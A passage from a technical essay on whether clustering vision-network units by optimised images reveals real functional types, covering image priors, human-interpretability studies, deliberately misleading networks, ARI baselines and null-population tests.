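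The hidden units of the transformer's feed-forward blocks may be a better choice, because each has its own nonlinear step, which makes it a distinct part of the network. A researcher could record them for one token near the centre and restrict the stimulus to that token's patch and its neighbours. It is an open question whether this would give more meaningful clusters than the other two options.

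### A first layer to try

The layer inside the V4 surrogate is a natural first target because Burg and colleagues have already optimised images through it, and their settings provide a starting point. The layer belongs to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which learned from images that its trainers had altered slightly to mislead it.

The experiment would also help answer a criticism of the V4 research. One of the journal's reviewers asked Willeke and colleagues which functional groups ResNet-50 contains before anyone fits it to neurons, and whether the network was "just re-stating what it already knows". The team replied in February 2026 that their images had excited real neurons more strongly than matching photographs did. They planned to expand this discussion but did not announce the test the reviewer suggested.

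Their reply is a good defence of the individual images but a weaker defence of the groups, because neurons could respond well to their preferred images and still form a continuum that the surrogate divides into pieces.

Clustering the 1,024 channels would show what groups the network already contains. A closer comparison with V4 would cluster artificial neurons, each a random combination of the channels with about as many nonzero weights as a typical V4 neuron has in the surrogate. If these also formed about twelve clusters with similar curves and textures, the V4 recordings would have contributed little to the clustering result. If they formed only unstable clusters, the case for real groups in V4 would be stronger.

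### The search for earlier attempts

As of December 2026, a search of papers, workshop proceedings and public code finds no application of the algorithm to the hidden units of an artificial network, though unpublished attempts may exist.

A lack of software is probably not the reason. The neuroscience group sinzlab offers a public package that optimises images for any model the user supplies, but the package doesn't do the clustering. Burg and colleagues also promised to release their code, although the new data they suggest for future work are all recordings from living tissue.

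Related research on artificial networks addresses different questions. *Feature Visualization* describes earlier work that grouped training images, rather than units, by clustering the network's activations, and then optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) looks for meaningful combinations of units, because many single units respond to several unrelated features. If those combinations describe a layer better than its channels do, they may also be better to cluster.

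## What an optimised image shows about a unit

With 20 clusters, the clustering algorithm assigns a channel to a cluster by comparing only 20 of its activations, all of them responses to synthetic images. The clusters are useful only if those responses help predict how the channel behaves on ordinary images.

### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Plain gradient ascent does not force neighbouring pixels to change together. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that the gradient often has large components at high frequencies, meaning patterns that alternate every few pixels. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, which are gradual changes.

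Suppose, for example, that a unit adds up its responses to one coarse pattern and 20 fine ones. Its response per unit of strength is 1 for the coarse pattern and 0.5 for each fine one. In a typical photograph, each fine pattern is only a fiftieth as strong as the coarse one, so all 20 together contribute at most 17% of the response. For an image of fixed overall strength, the response is greatest when each pattern's strength is proportional to the unit's sensitivity to it. The fine patterns then contribute 83%, so the optimised image looks like noise, although the unit mostly detects the coarse pattern in photographs.

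A norm limit doesn't prevent this, because it caps the image's total strength but doesn't affect how the search divides that strength between patterns. Clipping stops the search from making a few pixels extremely bright, but it still allows fine noise.

The problem also occurs with newer networks and methods. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the same artefacts in a search for images that match a network's internal representation of concepts such as "cat" or "pool table". Its remedy is to transform the image at random after every optimisation step.

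### How priors change the image

Researchers call such a remedy an image prior because it builds in an assumption about what images look like. A smoothness penalty, for example, lowers the score when neighbouring pixels differ, and blurring has a similar effect. A random shift of one pixel, by contrast, reverses a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, so the changes made at one step tend to cancel those made at another. Coarse patterns keep growing because small shifts barely alter them.

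These priors only make small patches look natural. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for "bell pepper" may contain pieces of pepper scattered throughout. A stronger prior is a generator, a second network trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search then changes the generator's 4,096 input numbers instead of the pixels. The resulting images have natural colours and whole objects, but they vary little and resemble the photographs that activate the unit most.

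Adversarial training changes the network instead of the search, and should weaken the network's response to fine patterns. The ResNet-50 in the V4 surrogate was trained this way. In the example above, if the sensitivity to each fine pattern fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the coarse pattern would contribute 83% of the response to the optimised image, even without smoothing. But adversarial training doesn't help with an existing network, because retraining it produces a different network with different units.

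Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, measured how much the choice of method matters. They optimised images for the output units of ResNet-50, each of which stands for a known class, and checked whether the network assigned each image to the intended class. They also showed the images to CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with text.

| Method | Main constraint on the image | ResNet-50 correct | CLIP correct |
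|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | Search over frequencies instead of pixels | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | Keep each frequency as strong as in a typical image | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | Match summary statistics of the network's features | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | Match the features' full distribution in real photographs | 99.9% | 67% |

CLIP recognised 69% of real photographs, so VITAL's images were nearly as recognisable. However, VITAL uses photographs of the class as a reference, which may partly explain why its images are recognisable. Görgün and colleagues raise a similar concern that, when a generator is used, it is unclear which parts of an image come from the generator and which from the network under study.

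They also mapped images of five dog breeds by the activity the images produced in the network's last hidden layer. The Fourier images for all five breeds fell on a single point, away from any real photograph, while VITAL's images fell among photographs of the right breed. A clustering algorithm that used images like the Fourier ones could hardly separate the five breeds' units. The objective $J_c$ would push the images further apart than in this test, but the prior would still restrict which differences the search could use.

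The prior can therefore change the clusters as well as the look of the images. A researcher can test this by clustering the same layer with two or three priors. If the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between priors is clearly lower than between restarts with one prior, the clusters partly reflect the choice of prior. VITAL would be slow for this test, since it needs two to three minutes per image for hidden units. Twenty clusters and 30 rounds would take 20 to 30 hours.

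### What people learn from optimised images

Two experiments tested whether optimised images help people predict what a channel will respond to. Both used InceptionV1 and made the images with a popular method that combines a frequency-based search with random transformations.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants images that a channel responded to most and least. The participants then chose which of two new photographs excited the channel more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ten participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimised images and 92% when they were photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, 72% against 91%, and experts did no better than lay people.

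When participants saw only one exciting image, which is all the basic algorithm gives each cluster, accuracy fell to about 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. Even these scores are probably inflated, because participants chose between two photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's range.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task for 323 online participants. In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the one they thought excited the channel more. They were right 68% of the time with optimised images, 66–67% with photographs or other kinds of examples, and 60% with no examples. Always picking the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63%.

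Newer methods may do better. In a study with 58 participants, Görgün and colleagues found that people rated VITAL's images as more similar than MACO's images to the photographs that excite a hidden unit. But these similarity ratings don't test whether people can predict a unit's response.

These results matter for naming a cluster, since a person who sees only its most discriminative stimulus (MDS) may describe it wrongly. They matter less for forming the clusters, because the algorithm uses the activations directly. For clustering, it matters more whether units that respond alike to optimised images also respond alike to photographs.

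### Networks built to mislead

A unit's optimised image can show something completely different from what the unit responds to in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by altering networks on purpose. In InceptionV1, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images. The new circuit passes on the activation of a unit that detects, say, feathers when the input is a photograph, and the activation of a doughnut unit when the input is an optimised image. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its maximally exciting input (MEI) shows a doughnut.

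The team swapped the images for the whole last layer this way, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The clustering algorithm, if run on this layer, would probably group the altered unit with doughnut detectors, provided the added classifier recognised the discriminative images as synthetic.

A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that optimised images usually produce much higher activations than photographs. The team added filters to ResNet-50 that are inactive on photographs and dominate the output only at those higher activations. All 512 channels of one layer then had nearly identical MEIs, and accuracy did not change.

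Because few researchers will face a sabotaged network, the team also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They optimised an image for each class and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes. The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

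The experiment shows that an optimised image can excite a unit through quite different earlier features than a photograph would. It doesn't show that clusters in a hidden layer would be wrong, because the team optimised images for the output and found the mismatch in earlier layers, while the algorithm reads its responses in the same layer it optimises for.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what a unit's most and least activating images can reveal. Suppose a researcher knows these two images and the activations they produce. Guessing that any other image produces an activation midway between the two gives an error of at most half the difference between them. Without strong assumptions about the unit, no method can guarantee a smaller error. For example, two units could share both extreme images even if one responds only to a particular curve and the other to almost anything except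 a blank screen.

The clustering algorithm has *K* responses per unit instead of two, but a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so twenty responses, or even a thousand, leave much of the unit's behaviour undetermined. However, the proof covers the worst case, and trained units may be far more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion about it.

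### Staying closer to photographs

Keeping the images, and the responses to them, closer to the natural range can reduce the risk. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) shows how far outside that range an unrestricted search can go. In a model that predicts brain activity, an optimised image produced a response in the face area about four times as strong as a photograph of a face did. The comparison used only one photograph, and others might have produced a stronger response, but a fourfold difference is large.

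Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose replacing the single best image with a collection of images. The collection must reach a chosen average activation and otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. The solution is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of image *x* among natural images, $s(x)$ is the unit's activation on that image, β sets how strongly activation counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, an image with an activation of 5 gains 7.4 times as much weight as one with an activation of 3. Strange images stay rare, however strongly they excite the unit, because $p(x)$ is tiny for them.

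The usual way to collect natural examples is to keep only images whose activation exceeds a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with their rule in a two-dimensional simulation. At the same average activation, the cut-off moved the distribution further from the natural one (0.42 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1). Raising the target slightly also changed the selection about twice as much with the cut-off as with their rule. They then applied the rule to DINOv3, a recent vision model, using a diffusion model to generate the images.

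The same idea could work for clusters if $J_c$ replaced $s(x)$. Each cluster would get a set of fairly natural images that distinguish it from the others, and the algorithm could assign units by their average response to those images. However, the diffusion model is a learned prior, so the concern about generators applies to it too.

### Exciting and discriminative images

Even a perfectly natural MDS can give a misleading description of a cluster. Its purpose is to tell clusters apart, so it leaves out whatever they have in common.

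Suppose that two clusters both respond to feature A, and that the first also responds to B and the second to C. Each responds three times as strongly to A as to its own second feature. The image has a fixed strength of 4, and the features don't overlap:

| Image | Strength of A | Strength of B | First cluster's response | Second cluster's response | $J_c$ at τ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exciting for the first cluster | 3.8 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 0.32 |
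| Most discriminative for the first cluster | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.61 |

The discriminative image shows only B and produces less than a third of the cluster's maximum response. Someone who saw only this image would call the units B detectors, although A contributes 90% of their response to the most exciting image. Zhu and Cangelosi similarly point out that a classifier can give a class a high probability because the other classes' scores are low, even if its own score is modest.

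Leaving out shared features can also be an advantage. In one example from Zhuang and colleagues, a channel in the first layer of VGG-16 responded to regions of a photograph that contained several colours. After they suppressed the other channels, only green remained, which suggests the other colours had merely appeared in the same regions.

The MDS also depends on the other clusters in the layer. If a third cluster responded to B and some feature D, an image of B alone would no longer single out the first cluster. The image would also need some of A, even though the units in the first cluster had not changed. An MDS therefore describes a cluster only relative to a particular set of others, and splitting a distant cluster could change it.

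It would help to show two images for every cluster, its MDS and the image that maximises the cluster's average response regardless of how the other clusters respond. A few photographs that strongly excite the cluster would also help, since these worked well for Borowski and colleagues' participants.

### Units with several preferences

A unit is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of image. Suppose one responds with 5.0 to the dog cluster's image and 4.9 to the car cluster's. The algorithm assigns it to the dog cluster, and the final list doesn't show that it also detects cars. If the next version of the dog image excites it 2.2% less, the response falls to 4.89 and the unit moves to the car cluster. Many such units would lower the ARI between runs even if every unit's tuning were perfectly clear.

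A simple precaution is to report each unit's margin, the gap between its two highest responses divided by the highest. This unit has a margin of 2%, while one with responses of 9, 0 and 0 has a margin of 100%. A researcher could list units with small margins under both clusters, or leave them out when measuring agreement between runs.

A unit can also respond to different-looking images for a good reason. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, describe an output unit for "grocery store" that has to recognise both rows of produce and the front of a shop. To find such facets, they:

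1. collected the photographs of one class, or the 1,000 photographs out of 50,000 that excited a hidden unit most;
2. mapped them by the network's own activity, so that photographs the network treats alike lay close together;
3. divided the map into groups, ten for each output unit;
4. averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group;
5. started a separate gradient ascent from each average image.

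The images for the grocery-store unit included a shopfront, a scene with a cashier and several kinds of produce. The network's top label for some of these images was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. If a clustering algorithm happened to use one of those images, it could misclassify the unit as a fruit detector. The team found units with several facets in every layer, and more of them in higher layers. Because the user chooses the number of groups, ten facets don't mean that a unit has ten distinct preferences.

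Repeating the search from random noise would probably not reveal the other facets. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which different random starts usually led to the same image. So a cluster's units could have more than one preference even if its MDS looks the same in every run.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) presents a search for images that differ as much as possible from a starting image but still excite the unit. The search needs no gradients, and most of the images it found produced responses that would rank in the top 0.1% of responses to natural images. A unit can evidently respond about as strongly to a wide range of images as to its best photographs, and a single optimised image shows only one example from that range.

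### Several images for one cluster

Giving each cluster several images could capture more of this variety, but it matters how the responses are combined. Burg and colleagues' two-stimulus version multiplies the responses, which suits ON-OFF cells because they respond to both brightening and darkening.

Multiplying suits a family of dog detectors poorly if each one also responds to something else. The numbers below are invented:

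| Unit | Dog image | Car image | Product | Larger response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs or cars | 5 | 4.9 | 24.5 | 5 |
| Dogs or flowers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Dogs only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The product separates the unit that responds to either dogs or cars from the other two only because the search happened to pair a dog with a car. All three units detect dogs equally well. If every unit had its own unrelated second preference, the algorithm would need almost as many clusters as units. A unit with ten facets is also a problem, because its product is zero whenever it doesn't respond to one of the cluster's images.

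Taking the larger response would keep the three dog detectors together. But it would also let pure dog detectors and pure car detectors share a cluster that has one dog image and one car image, and it would no longer separate ON-OFF cells from ON cells. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of unit a layer contains could try both rules and see which rule's clusters work better on photographs.

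### Checking the clusters on photographs

Burg and colleagues test their clusters on held-out neurons, but with the same optimised stimuli. The comparison with known mouse types provides only a partial check with other stimuli. For an artificial network, a thorough check is cheap:

1. Record every channel's activation for 10,000 or more photographs that played no part in the clustering.
2. Standardise each channel, then subtract the layer's average response to each photograph. Otherwise all channels might look alike simply because they respond more to high contrast.
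3. Correlate each channel's responses with the average response of the other channels in its cluster.
4. Repeat step 3 for random clusters of the same sizes, and for clusters made directly from the responses to a separate set of photographs.

The sizes have to match because averaging over more channels raises the correlation. If every pair of channels in a cluster has a correlation of ρ, a channel's correlation with the average of *n* others is

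$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

With ρ = 0.2, this gives 0.37 for a cluster of 10 channels and 0.44 for a cluster of 100, although the channels are equally similar in both.

If the clusters made from the optimised images do no better than random ones, the images have sorted the channels by behaviour that hardly matters for photographs. If they do nearly as well as clusters made from photographs, the *K* images have captured most of the grouping in the channels' responses to photographs. A good clustering can also score poorly when channels in the same family prefer different angles, because they respond to different photographs unless the researcher rotates the photographs too.

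An automated version of Borowski and colleagues' task would make the result easier to understand. For each channel, a computer would pick one photograph that excites the channel strongly and one that doesn't, then check whether the other channels in the cluster also respond more to the first. Guessing would be right half the time. The test should also include pairs with less extreme differences, since those are closer to the channel's usual inputs.

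The comparison should also include a version of the algorithm that doesn't synthesise images. The procedure for one layer already records about 10,000 photographs to standardise the channels. Instead of running gradient ascent, this version could calculate $J_c$ for each photograph and use the highest-scoring one as the cluster's stimulus. This takes almost no extra computation and needs no image prior. However, the best image for a cluster may not be in the collection, and, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey, a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch. If the resulting clusters still predict new photographs just as well, the optimised images aren't needed to find the clusters, though they remain useful for illustrating them.

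## Telling separate types from slices of a continuum

Clusters can pass the check on photographs without being types. If an algorithm cuts a continuum into pieces, the channels within each piece will respond to new photographs more like each other than like the rest of the layer. A functional type must also be separated from other channels by a gap, which the clustering algorithm doesn't test for.

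Agreement between repeated runs is commonly used but weak evidence that clusters are real, because arbitrary slices of a continuum can also agree well from run to run.

### How well arbitrary cuts agree

A simple calculation, which comes from none of the papers, compares two clustering runs on a continuum. The units are edge detectors whose preferred directions are spread evenly around a circle, so there are no gaps and no separate types. One run cuts the circle into *K* equal arcs, and the other does the same with its borders shifted by a fraction *f* of an arc.

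Now pick two units at random. The chance that they share an arc is 1/*K* in each run. Every arc from the first run overlaps two arcs from the second, which contain the fractions 1 − *f* and *f* of its units. The chance that the pair shares an arc in both runs is therefore ((1 − *f*)² + *f*²)/*K*. If the two runs were unrelated it would be 1/*K*², and if they were identical it would be 1/*K*. These values give an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of

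$$\text{ARI} = \frac{(1-f)^2 + f^2 - \frac{1}{K}}{1 - \frac{1}{K}}$$

If every offset is equally likely, (1 − *f*)² + *f*² averages 2/3, which gives an average ARI of 0.61 for 7 clusters and 0.64 for 12. Burg and colleagues' repeat runs scored 0.67 for the seven mouse clusters and 0.53 for the twelve V4 clusters, so arbitrary cuts could have produced similar scores. In the retina, tiling, cell shapes and gene activity all show independently that types exist. There is no such evidence for V4, and an ARI of 0.53 is little evidence that its clusters are separate types.

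The circle is a simple case, with one dimension, equal arcs and no noise. Extra dimensions lower the agreement. If the units varied around two circles at once, and each run cut them into a 4 × 4 grid with random offsets, the average agreement would be 0.41. Noise in the assignments would lower it further.

Other features of a continuum can also raise the agreement between runs. Suppose the units are spread evenly along a line with two ends, such as a range from small to large receptive fields. K-means, which minimises the spread within clusters, then has only one best set of cuts. Runs that find it agree perfectly, even though there are no gaps between the units.

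Real types can also score worse than a continuum. If each run merges 14 perfectly distinct types of equal size into seven random pairs, two runs will have an ARI of only 0.46 on average. An ARI computed at only one number of clusters can therefore mislead in either direction.

### Looking for a peak

Varying the number of clusters is more informative. The table extends the same calculation to 14 and 28 clusters. With 28, every run splits each of the 14 types into random halves.

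| Number of clusters | Average ARI, circular continuum | Average ARI, 14 separate types |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 14 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The continuum gives a nearly flat ARI curve, while the types give a sharp peak at the true number of types. Real data would be less tidy. If two types resemble each other more than any others do, most runs will merge that pair first, so the ARI stays high even with fewer clusters than types, which makes the peak less sharp.

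*Learning to cluster neuronal function* applies this test to the mouse primary visual cortex (V1), using 54,569 excitatory neurons from seven mice that viewed natural images. The team uses DECEMber's clustering term, which pulls the surrogate's readout weights into groups, to test whether V1 has separate types. If V1 has them, the term should make the groups more consistent or the predictions better. Otherwise, a strong enough clustering term must erase real differences between neurons, which should make the predictions worse.

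The team tried every multiple of five from 5 to 60 clusters and compared surrogates trained from three different random starts. The ARI was about twice as high as when they clustered an ordinary surrogate's weights, but it had no clear peak at any number. Once the clustering term was strong enough to hurt the predictions, making it stronger no longer raised the ARI. But the clusters kept looking more separate on two-dimensional maps of the readout weights, so judging by the maps would have favored the models with the worst predictions.

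Some of the disagreement came from the clustering step alone. Refitting a mixture of Gaussians to the same weights from a new random start changed the groups considerably when there were many of them. Above 25 clusters, the refits agreed with each other only about as well as DECEMber's clusters did across separately trained surrogates.

The team concludes that excitatory neurons in mouse V1 form a functional continuum, with some local structure that would explain the higher ARI. They also cite studies that found no clear boundaries in these neurons' shapes or electrical properties. The conclusion seems reasonable, but a missing ARI peak is good evidence only if the test produces a peak where types are known to exist. The team ran a similar sweep on mouse retinal cells but discusses only the improvement over ordinary clustering, not whether the ARI peaked.

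### What the marmoset result adds

DECEMber's clusters in the marmoset retina matched the labelled types and were stable across three random starts, with an ARI of 0.96 between runs. The surrogate still predicted responses well.

Burg and colleagues also reported a median ARI of 0.96 for their marmoset clusters, but one cluster contained 92% of the cells, so the clustering barely separated the labelled types. In the other study, equally stable clusters separated the labelled types almost completely.

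The labels are not fully independent evidence, because they came from k-means applied to each cell's spike-triggered average and the timing of its spikes, and the team kept cells whose receptive fields violated the tiling rule. DECEMber's success shows that two functional descriptions of the same cells lead to the same groups. In a second marmoset retina, the 38 OFF parasol and 35 ON parasol cells were so clearly separated that DECEMber, k-means and a mixture of Gaussians all recovered the labels perfectly.

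For V4, DECEMber again doubled the ARI. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* describes Willeke and colleagues' groups as a suggestion, since nobody has confirmed them with independent biological measurements. Neither DECEMber's clusters nor those of Burg and colleagues match these groups perfectly.

The main V4 analysis left out 144 neurons without a group label and 100 labelled "not properly clustered". When the team put all 244 back, the ARI varied more between runs, perhaps because some of these neurons lie between the groups. A continuum would contain such neurons, and removing them can make it appear to have gaps. Burg and colleagues also used a version of this grouping to select their V4 neurons, so their population may look more divided than V4 is. A test for gaps between clusters of a network's channels should therefore include the ambiguous channels.

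### Running the sweep on a network

To run this sweep with Burg and colleagues' algorithm, a researcher would have to turn off splitting and fix the number of clusters for each run. With 500 steps per image and 30 rounds per run, three runs at every multiple of five from 5 to 60 clusters would take 17.6 million passes through the network, which is fewer than training usually takes.

If each channel is unlike all the others, the curve may not peak until every channel has its own cluster. For a layer with 1,024 channels, the sweep should therefore include at least a few runs with well over 60 clusters. A rise at the very end is uninformative, because the ARI is 1 by definition when every channel has its own cluster.

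### Evidence from maps of cortical neurons

A method that doesn't use a surrogate also supports the idea that mouse V1 is a continuum. In *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026) built encoding manifolds from recorded responses to still and drifting stripes in V1 and five higher visual areas. The manifolds for all six areas were continuous. Retinal cells form separate clusters on such manifolds, so the method can evidently detect gaps.

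The V1 result also agrees with the group's earlier one, although the stimuli, recording equipment and laboratory were different. Dyballa and colleagues caution that untested stimuli might still reveal clusters.

Their maps also show that distinct biological cell types can overlap in function and form a continuum. The team sorted neurons by the width of their electrical spikes, which roughly separates excitatory neurons (broad spikes) from inhibitory ones (narrow spikes). They hadn't used spike width to make the map, but the two groups were concentrated in different parts of it, with no gap between them. Channels on a continuum in a vision network could likewise differ in some other way, such as which later channels they connect to.

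### Comparing with a population that has no gaps

A peak is hard to judge by eye, and a score such as the ARI needs a baseline. One solution is a null population that resembles the real one in most respects but has no clusters.

*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes a test of this kind called ePAIRS, which the study applied to neurons in two areas of the cortex:

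1. Describe each neuron by a list of its responses.
2. Measure the angle between each neuron's list and those of its three nearest neighbours, and take the median.
3. Draw an artificial population from a single multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian) with the same covariance as the real data.
4. Repeat step 2 for the artificial neurons and compare the two sets of angles.

If the real neurons form clusters, their neighbours should lie at smaller angles than in the artificial population.

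Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used a similar null population on a much larger scale. They analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded while the mice turned a wheel to move a picture to the middle of a screen. For each neuron, they estimated how strongly its activity depended on eight variables, including the picture's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, and licking. They grouped the neurons with k-means and calculated the silhouette score, which compares a neuron's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. They then repeated the analysis on Gaussian populations with the same mean and covariance.

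Within single regions, the neurons were more clustered than the null population only in a few primary sensory areas. When the team combined regions, they found clusters that reflected the brain's large-scale organisation. Similarly, if a researcher clustered units from several layers of an artificial network together, the groups might simply be the layers.

*Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, lists the area devoted to vision among those with specialised neurons. The studies describe neurons very differently, so this does not necessarily contradict the evidence that mouse V1 is a continuum. The eight task variables in the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reveal little about which visual patterns a neuron prefers. A neuron's dependence on them can also reflect the position of its receptive field. A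 V1 neuron whose field covers the picture will depend on which side the picture is on, while a neuron that computes the same function elsewhere in the visual field may not. Position alone could therefore produce some of the clusters, though Posani and colleagues would have to test this.

### Why a Gaussian null population isn't enough

Data can also look more clustered than a Gaussian without having any gaps. Suppose a population is spread evenly along a line and the algorithm cuts it in the middle. By direct calculation, the average silhouette score is 0.63. A Gaussian null population cut in the middle scores only 0.55, because it has more units near the cut and some far out in the tails.

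The problem is likely to be worse for artificial channels. Many of them are zero for most images and very active for a few, so their activations are far from Gaussian. Beating a Gaussian null population would then show that the channels respond rarely and strongly, which researchers already know.

There is also a practical difficulty. The clustering algorithm has to optimise images for the null units, so each one must be a function of the image and not just a list of random numbers. Random mixtures of the layer's own channels would work. If $r_i(x)$ is the response of channel *i* to image *x*, $\bar r(x)$ is the average over all *N* channels, and the $g_{ij}$ are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, then null unit *j* is

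$$u_j(x) = \bar r(x) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{ij}\,\bigl(r_i(x) - \bar r(x)\bigr)$$

For any set of images, units made this way follow a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real channels. The algorithm can compute their gradients through the network as usual.

A second null population could better preserve the channels' rare, strong responses. Each unit would blend two randomly chosen channels with weights cos θ and sin θ, where θ is a random angle between 0 and 90 degrees. These units would fill the space between the channels in each pair. A researcher could run the whole algorithm on the real channels and on both null populations, then compare the final scores, the number of clusters and the ARI between runs. If the blended units produce images as selective and clusters as stable as the real channels do, the clusters in the real layer are not evidence of types.

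The comparison could also reveal a layer with neither types nor a continuum, where gaps separate all the units and none of them form groups. Suppose a layer has 1,024 channels and no two have anything in common, so their response lists are all at right angles. In a Gaussian null population with the same covariance, a unit's nearest neighbours would typically be about 85 degrees away, because there are so many units to choose from. The real channels would be further apart than the null units, which ePAIRS could detect because its test is two-sided.

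The cortex may be somewhat similar. According to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, cortical neurons respond to several variables and rarely duplicate each other. That would be a problem for Burg and colleagues' algorithm, which relies on near-copies.

### Whether members of a cluster are interchangeable

If a cluster is a type, then knowing which cluster a cell belongs to should be almost as good as knowing which cell it is. Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2002), in *An information theoretic approach to the functional classification of neurons*, turn this idea into a measurement. Suppose someone sees a response *r* to a known stimulus *s* without knowing which cell produced it. The response gives some information about the cell's identity *i*, and some about its class *C*. The classes are good if the ratio

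$$\frac{I(r; C \mid s)}{I(r; i \mid s)}$$

is close to 1 with far fewer classes than cells. Here *I* is mutual information, measured in bits and averaged over stimuli. Consider four cells whose responses are all easy to tell apart. Identifying one takes 2 bits, and two classes of two cells provide only 1, so the ratio is 0.5. If the cells are instead two pairs of exact copies, a response can never reveal more than the pair, and the ratio is 1.

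The team recorded 21 ganglion cells from a salamander retina during 100 repeats of a 20-second flicker. The flicker was the same across the whole screen, so the positions of the receptive fields didn't matter. Starting with every cell in its own class, they repeatedly merged the two classes whose merger lost the least information. They recovered the traditional ON, slow OFF and fast OFF classes, and divided the 19 fast OFF cells into five subclasses, which they describe as "not sharply distinct".

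They then checked whether the differences within subclasses were just noise by randomly dividing each cell's 100 repeats into two halves and treating the halves as separate cells. Every half's nearest neighbour was the other half of the same cell, so even cells in the same subclass responded in reliably different ways. More than 80% of pairs could be told apart after an average of only three spikes.

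This doesn't rule out types, because cells of the same type can still be distinguishable from each other. A test for types therefore has to compare a cell's distance to others in its cluster with its distance to the nearest cells outside the cluster. In the salamander retina, the distances between different cells formed a continuous range, clearly larger than the distances between halves. With 21 cells and a single kind of stimulus, it is hard to say whether a larger sample would have revealed gaps in that range.

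The method needs changes for an artificial network. Without noise, the two halves of a unit's repeats would be identical, and any two units that differed even slightly could be told apart perfectly. Identifying one of 1,024 distinguishable channels takes 10 bits, and knowing which of 32 equal clusters it belongs to always provides 5 of them, whether the clusters are types or arbitrary slices. A researcher would have to add noise to the activations, and the amount of noise would determine how many classes seem necessary. Reporting the ratio for several noise levels is better than choosing one.

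The halves could use different photographs instead of repeated ones. The researcher would cluster the channels by their responses to one half, then check on the other half whether each channel is still much closer to its own cluster than to the next one. The researcher should also run this check on a null population, because neighbours on a continuum will stay neighbours too.

### A network whose groups are known

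All of these tests could fail in unexpected ways, so it would help to try them on networks where the answer is known. Bertram and colleagues' digit classifiers are good candidates. The team trained 20 with the extra term that groups hidden units by their preferred digit, and 20 without it.

Standard measures of similarity between networks hardly changed. For example, representational similarity analysis, which compares which images a whole population of units responds to similarly, averaged 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the grouped ones. A measure that compares the shapes of encoding manifolds fell from 0.958 to 0.502. It is based on Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is computed by searching for the matching between two manifolds that best preserves the distances within each, so it doesn't require knowing which units correspond across networks.

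A network can therefore match a brain area on a standard similarity score even if its units are organised quite differently, so finding separate types in the brain area would not imply that the network has them too.

The team also increased the strength of the extra term in steps from 0 to 50. The similarity of the maps to the ordinary network's map fell steadily from 1.00 to 0.28, while accuracy never dropped below 98.3%. A researcher could run Burg and colleagues' algorithm at each step to find out how strong the grouping has to be before the algorithm, a peak in the ARI or a null comparison detects it.

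The hidden layer has 800 units, in 32 channels with 25 positions each. Each unit's receptive field covers 10 × 10 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, so it takes in only part of a digit. Two units in the same channel apply the same filter, but they may respond most to different digits because strokes appear in different places. If the algorithm centred each image on the unit's receptive field, as it does for retinal cells, it would put these two units together and miss the groups that training created. The test should therefore use images of the whole digit and treat each of the 800 units separately.

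Units in the ordinary networks can also be labeled by preferred digit, since every unit responds most to some digit. So clusters that match these labels are not enough to show that a method can find gaps. A useful method should find types in the grouped networks and none in the ordinary ones. If it raised no false alarms in 20 ordinary networks, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, so it would be worth training more of them, which takes little compute at this size.

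Bertram and colleagues point out that the extra term sharpened the units' tuning as well as grouping them, so a method might pass the test by detecting sharp tuning alone. A third set of networks with sharp tuning but no groups would control for this. The team suggests trying to match the sharpness with other training penalties.

### Sorting a second network's units

Networks trained from different random starting weights offer a further test. If types result from the task and the photographs, they should appear in each network, and images made for one should also sort the units of another:

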